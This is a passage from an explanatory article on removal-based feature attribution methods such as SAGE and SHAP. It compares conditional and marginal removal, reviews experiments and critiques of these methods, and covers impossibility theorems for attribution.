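### Comparing 80 combinations

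To test the framework, Covert and colleagues implemented 80 combinations of choices, 68 of them new. They explained a different model behaviour on each of three datasets: single predictions on census data, losses on single images of handwritten digits, and the loss over a dataset of breast cancer patients. On all three, they compared five summary techniques: removing one feature, adding one feature, the mean when a feature is included (used in RISE), the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value.

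The census task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from 12 features, using boosted trees. Six ways of removing features made 30 methods. One of the six was to train a separate model for every subset, which is feasible with only 12 features. Another was a surrogate model, here a neural network trained with the objective

$$\min_F \; \mathbb{E}_X \mathbb{E}_S\left[\ell(F(X_S), f(X))\right].$$

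With squared error or cross-entropy, the best possible surrogate gives exactly the conditional average if the hidden features are chosen independently of their values. For each training example, Covert and colleagues drew the number of visible features at random, then a subset of that size. Drawing subsets uniformly would work in theory, but with many features, nearly all subsets would contain about half of them, so the surrogate would rarely be trained on small or large ones. A trained surrogate also saves time because it needs one run per subset, while marginal removal in these tests averaged 512 runs. *InstaSHAP* (2025), a later method for computing Shapley explanations quickly, also relies on a surrogate trained with hidden features.

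Covert and colleagues explained the predictions for 256 people with all 30 methods and measured the distances between the explanations. Among the summary techniques, RISE's mean when included differed greatly from the other four, as expected of a score that does not measure a change. Shapley and Banzhaf values were fairly close. Among the removal approaches, default values and uniform draws differed from the rest. Marginal removal gave almost the same results as drawing each hidden feature independently, which suggests that the features were weakly related or that the model made little use of their relationships.

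The surrogate came closest to the separately trained models in correlation and mean squared error, although it made more occasional large errors than the other approaches. Covert and colleagues treated the separate models as the best available approximation of true conditional removal. The comparison therefore supports using the surrogate for conditional removal, but cannot show that conditional removal is the right goal. The separate models are also an imperfect standard, because they match conditional removal exactly only if all of them are optimal.

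The breast cancer data covered 510 patients, and the task was to identify the molecular subtype of the tumour. To prevent overfitting, Covert and colleagues used only 100 of the 17,814 genes. They drew ten random sets of 100 and kept the one that gave the best predictions, so that it would include enough relevant genes. They then ranked the genes with 25 methods, trained new models on the top 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 genes from each ranking, and averaged the losses.

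Surrogate removal with Shapley values performed best overall. This combination is close to SAGE's original definition, although the 2020 experiments used marginal removal. RISE's mean when included did about as well, even though it had behaved oddly on the census data, so the results support surrogate removal more strongly than they support Shapley values. Removal with uniform draws did consistently badly. Adding one gene at a time also did poorly, perhaps because it ignores interactions between genes. Single-gene models had beaten SAGE on breast cancer data in 2020, but that test used random sets of genes rather than the top-ranked ones.

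Most of the 25 methods ranked ESR1 first, a gene with a well-documented link to breast cancer. Further down the rankings, the Shapley scores depended more on the summary technique than on the removal approach, since they correlated more strongly with Shapley scores from other removal approaches than with other summaries of the same game. Several other highly ranked genes also had known links to breast or other cancers, but Covert and colleagues did not use such links to grade the methods because associations are hard to verify from the literature.

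### Outside the framework

The framework leaves out methods that never remove a set of features. A gradient method measures how quickly the prediction changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. Sarpong and Commey explain that a feature may have a large effect on a prediction and still have a gradient near zero if the model's output is flat around that input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Propagation methods pass the prediction back through a neural network, layer by layer, and divide it among the inputs by fixed rules. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 framework included two propagation methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, so the later framework is broader overall but does not contain everything in the earlier one.

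Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) connect the two families in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. They build on the 2021 framework by adding interactions, the part of a group's value that no smaller group accounts for. In the earlier example with a copied feature, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have a predictive power of 1 alone, and their interaction is −1 because they carry the same information. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so $X_1$ gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, a score that does not reveal the overlap on its own.

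Fumagalli and colleagues classify methods by how they fill in hidden features and how much of each interaction they count toward a feature's score. Adding one feature to the empty set counts none of the interaction, the Shapley value gives each feature involved an equal share, and removing one feature from the full set counts all of it. When hidden features take fixed baseline values, the interactions match the terms of a Taylor expansion, which rebuilds a function from its derivatives. Earlier work had used those terms to describe most popular gradient methods, so gradient and removal-based methods share a mathematical basis.

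In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) keep the three choices but restrict them to methods that produce scores, which lets them state the choices more precisely and prove more about them. They also propose guarantees about how the scores relate to the model's function, because the usual game-theoretic properties can be a poor guide to how a method behaves, as the dummy property was for the copied feature.

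Removal is also used to explain language models, where the features can be the words of a prompt. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces a word with a special mask token and cites Covert and colleagues on the point that blurring does not remove everything. The framework would class masking as removal by default value, and the removal is complete in the sense that the token does not depend on the hidden word. The paper also argues that masking avoids the artificial signals that zeros or averages can introduce. That seems likely only for models that learned to treat the token as a missing word. For other models, a sentence containing the token may be an unfamiliar input, like a photograph with a grey patch.

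## What can feature attributions not tell us?

### Credit for correlated features

The choice between conditional and marginal removal matters most when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the model computes $x_1 + x_3$, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. Its SAGE scores depend on the removal method:

| Removal | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
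| Marginal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under marginal removal, revealing $x_2$ never changes a prediction, because the model does not use $x_2$ and the values filled in for $x_1$ are drawn independently of it. $X_2$ therefore adds nothing to any group, and $X_1$ gets all the credit that the two shared before.

Covert and colleagues defend conditional removal with an argument from the laws of probability. A classifier estimates the probability of each class given all the features. They propose reading a prediction from only some of the features in the same way, as the probability of each class given those features alone. Predictions from different subsets then constrain one another. For any distribution $q$ of the features,

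$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar{S}})\; q(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S).$$

The first factor in the sum is the model's prediction from all the features. The second is the probability of the hidden values given the visible ones. The sum therefore equals the prediction under conditional removal, and any other rule for filling in the values breaks the equation for some model. The proof also shows that hiding features in two steps gives the same result as hiding them all at once. A parallel proof covers models that predict a number.

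Marginal removal breaks the rule in the copied-feature example. It predicts 1 when $x_1 = +1$ and $x_2 = +1$ are both visible but 0 when only $x_2 = +1$ is visible, even though seeing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$.

The result depends on the distribution $q$. Replacing hidden features with default values is also consistent with the laws of probability, but only for an imaginary dataset in which those features always take their default values. Drawing each hidden feature independently is consistent with them for a dataset whose features are independent. Conditional removal is the only method consistent with them for the distribution the data come from. Covert and colleagues add that this consistency does not make the predictions correct.

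"Explaining by Removing" also cites psychology research in support of conditional removal. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people who imagine how a bad event might have gone differently tend to replace its surprising details with more likely ones. Conditional removal similarly gives more weight to more plausible alternatives.

The argument from probability is sound if we treat a prediction from partial information as the best estimate of $Y$ from a few features. But someone may instead want to know what the model would compute if an input changed, and the laws of probability do not determine how to fill in the other inputs for that question.

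### True to the model or true to the data

Covert and colleagues concede that the main drawback of conditional removal is that a feature can appear important even if the model does not use it. They accept that this may confuse users, and that other removal methods may be better for explaining how a model calculates its predictions. Another concern they list is that credit spreads among correlated features.

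Lundberg and Lee had addressed the same problem a few months earlier in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which they co-authored. The paper calls conditional removal "observational" and marginal removal "interventional". The second name reflects a causal argument for marginal removal that Dominik Janzing and colleagues made in 2019. They argued that the numbers a model receives cause its output, so testing one of them means setting it directly and breaking its usual link with the others. According to Chen and colleagues, Janzing's group objected that conditional scores can credit features that are irrelevant to the model. Marginal scores satisfy a stricter dummy property, under which a feature scores zero if changing it never changes the output.

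The objection to marginal removal is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, the models $x_1 + x_3$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2 + x_3$ make the same predictions in all four cases that can occur. When all three features are +1, marginal removal scores them 1, 0 and 1 for the first model and 11, −10 and 1 for the second. Conditional removal scores them 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for both. The marginal scores correctly show that the formulas differ, but the difference affects predictions only on inputs that never occur.

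Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and they give three examples. In the first, they used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI a score of zero, while conditional removal gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features the model uses.

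Conditional scores can help to detect bias. A lender might leave ethnicity out of a model that still relies on a close proxy for it, such as an applicant's neighbourhood. A conditional score for ethnicity can reveal this dependence, while a marginal score is always zero because ethnicity is not an input to the model. However, the conditional score does not show which input is the proxy, and Chen and colleagues note that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

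The second example concerned people who had been refused a loan and wanted to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and set up to ten of them to the dataset average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the marginal score is

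$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i),$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its mean. (For logistic regression, the linear output is the log odds of default.) The example illustrates what marginal scores measure, but is not independent evidence that they are better.

In the third example, the aim was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took real gene expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because the conditional scores gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, also improved the marginal ranking,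 so a better choice of model can provide some of the benefit of conditional removal.

Chen and colleagues concluded that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI. *Explaining by Removing*, which shares two authors with that paper, calls consistency with the real data distribution "the natural choice". Both papers find uses for each kind of score, but they lean towards different defaults.

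### The minimal axiom

A later criticism is aimed at SAGE's use in scientific discovery. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a "minimal axiom" for global scores. A feature should score zero if and only if it provides no further information about the outcome to someone who already knows all the other features:

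$$\phi_j = 0 \iff X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j},$$

where $X_{-j}$ stands for all features except $X_j$, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". They present this as a formal version of a definition from the SAGE paper, which describes important features as those whose absence makes the model perform worse.

Conditional SAGE fails the axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show this with two normally distributed features that have a correlation of 0.6, and an outcome that is a multiple of the first feature. The second feature adds nothing once the first is known, but its SAGE value is positive. With squared error and a perfect model, it receives 18% of the total, because it explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance in the outcome on its own and joins before the first feature in half of the possible orders.

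Marginal SAGE avoids this false positive if the model is the best possible one, because that model ignores the second feature. A trained model may still use that feature slightly. Reyero Lobo and colleagues expect training to filter out most uninformative features, and they report supporting experiments with several types of model.

The axiom applies only if no feature is an exact function of the others, which rules out the example with the copied feature. If it did apply there, $X_1$ and $X_2$ would both have to score zero, since each is redundant given the other. Ablation produced the same unhelpful scores.

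Chen and colleagues also had scientific discovery in mind, but they wanted credit to spread among correlated genes. The disagreement is partly about how good the model is. Spreading credit helps when the model has arbitrarily dropped a gene that matters, as a lasso can. If the model is close to the best possible one, spreading credit mainly gives credit to genes that are only correlated with the ones that matter.

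### Why tests of explanations are not neutral

In practice, attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Experiments may not settle which explanation is better, because most of them hide features and observe the model's output, which also requires choosing a removal method.

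Covert and colleagues used 100 MNIST images to show how much this choice matters. They explained a neural network's loss on each image with 25 methods and ranked the pixels by each method's scores. A deletion test hides the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the loss rises quickly, so a larger average loss is better. An insertion test hides the lowest-ranked pixels first, and a smaller average loss is better.

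They ran both tests with three ways of hiding pixels: setting them to zero, using a surrogate model, and using a new model trained on the true labels with some inputs missing. These are the results for two of the methods, both of which used Shapley values:

| How the test hides pixels | Deletion, default-value explanation | Deletion, surrogate explanation | Insertion, default-value explanation | Insertion, surrogate explanation |
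|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 4.443 | 0.134 | 0.347 |
| Surrogate | 0.466 | 3.151 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Model trained with missing inputs | 0.690 | 3.728 | 0.054 | 0.015 |

The default value was zero, which is also the value of a black pixel. Each explanation outperformed the others when the test hid pixels the same way that explanation did.

Black pixels help explain the reversal. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so a default-value explanation always gives it a score of zero. But blank areas can be informative, like the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 that distinguishes it from a 9. A surrogate explanation can score that gap as important, but doing so can't improve its result on a test that hides pixels by setting them to zero.

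The third test seems fairer because none of the explanations used the newly trained model. The surrogate explanation again did best, by a wide margin. But Covert and colleagues warn that this test still favours methods close to conditional removal, because a model trained with missing inputs also approximates conditional removal. The test also measures how much information the pixels contain, rather than how faithfully the explanation describes the original model. They advise users to choose a test that matches their purpose.

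The choice of test may also favour Shapley values. Covert and colleagues say Shapley values did well partly because insertion and deletion tests use subsets of every size, as the Shapley formula does. In their breast cancer comparison, they trained new models on the top-ranked genes, so a method could do well by finding informative genes, whether or not the original model used them.

### What a score cannot say about changing an input

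*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably show what would happen to a prediction if one input changed. For example, they cannot reliably show a loan applicant whether a higher income would help, or a doctor whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency property applied to one prediction, with the average taken over a baseline such as the training data. Linearity here concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's score to depend only on its own function, its own value and its own baseline distribution. Together, the two properties fix the scores for any such model:

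$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\left[f_j(X_j)\right].$$

This formula compares the function's value at $x_j$ with its average, so it doesn't show whether the function is rising or falling there.

Suppose two models use the same single feature. Its value is 0 for the applicant, −3 for half of the baseline cases and +3 for the other half. Between −1 and 1, model A outputs $x$ and model B outputs $-x$. Outside that range, both outputs continue in straight lines without jumps and reach −1 at −3 and at +3. Each model outputs 0 for the applicant and −1 on average over the baseline, so the feature's score is 1 in both. But a small increase in the applicant's value raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

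Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour that a user might want to tell apart. The class of models must be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size are, and the baseline must include values outside the local range. They treat the user's decision as a statistical test. Its sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. For any test based only on the scores,

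$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Guessing at random, without looking at the scores, achieves equality.

This is a worst-case guarantee over all models in the class, so it does not show that scores are useless for a typical trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They tested whether each method's scores could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, within 10% of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad (a smoothed version of gradients), and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

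SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average. It was never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but people do read its scores that way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 paper on eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues inferred from Shapley values near zero that a rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival, an inference that is invalid in general.

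The appendix limits the result to marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but proving it would need a different technique, and they leave that to future work. The theorems concern local explanations of a model's output, so they do not apply directly to SAGE. According to the theorems, SHAP has both of the properties in question, but having them does not make its scores informative about local changes. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary, which is that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once.

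To find out whether a prediction is sensitive to a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly by changing the feature many times within the range of interest and running the model each time. If the output can change only at a limited rate, the number of runs needed can be calculated in advance. For a model whose output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, they consider whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five runs detect such sensitivity to a single feature more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changed together, it takes about 20,000 runs, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

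Direct queries answer only the question the user asks and do not summarise the model. Like marginal removal, they may also produce an input that could never occur, because they change one feature while holding the others fixed.

### Choosing features and reading scores

A ranking by Shapley values does not necessarily identify the best set of features to keep. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen have argued that the Shapley properties do not guarantee a good subset. A variation on the copied-feature example shows why. If the outcome is $2X_1 + X_3$ and the model is perfect, the conditional SAGE values are 2 for $X_1$, 2 for its copy $X_2$ and 1 for $X_3$. The top two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have a combined predictive power of 4, while $X_1$ and $X_3$ have 5. Symmetry requires $X_1$ and $X_2$ to have equal scores, even though either one is useless once the other has been chosen.

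Choosing features by their scores can also mean passing over a more predictive one. With ten identical copies of $X_1$, each would score 0.4, so someone keeping only the top feature would choose $X_3$, which has a predictive power of 1, over a copy with a predictive power of 4. Marginal removal solves this problem only if the model relies on a single copy. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also object that keeping the highest-ranked features doesn't control how often irrelevant ones are selected.

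Readers can misinterpret even a correct score. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that detailed explanations may overload people and give them a false sense of understanding. They cite Lage and colleagues, who found that longer explanations took more time and effort to understand and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions. Covert and colleagues suggest grouping related features or using global explanations instead of many local ones. These changes make an explanation easier to read, but they leave out detail and do not prevent mistakes about what a score means.

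Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that researchers who publish attributions can use to report the assumptions behind the scores. Readers could then tell whether a score of zero means that the model ignores a feature or that the feature carries no information.
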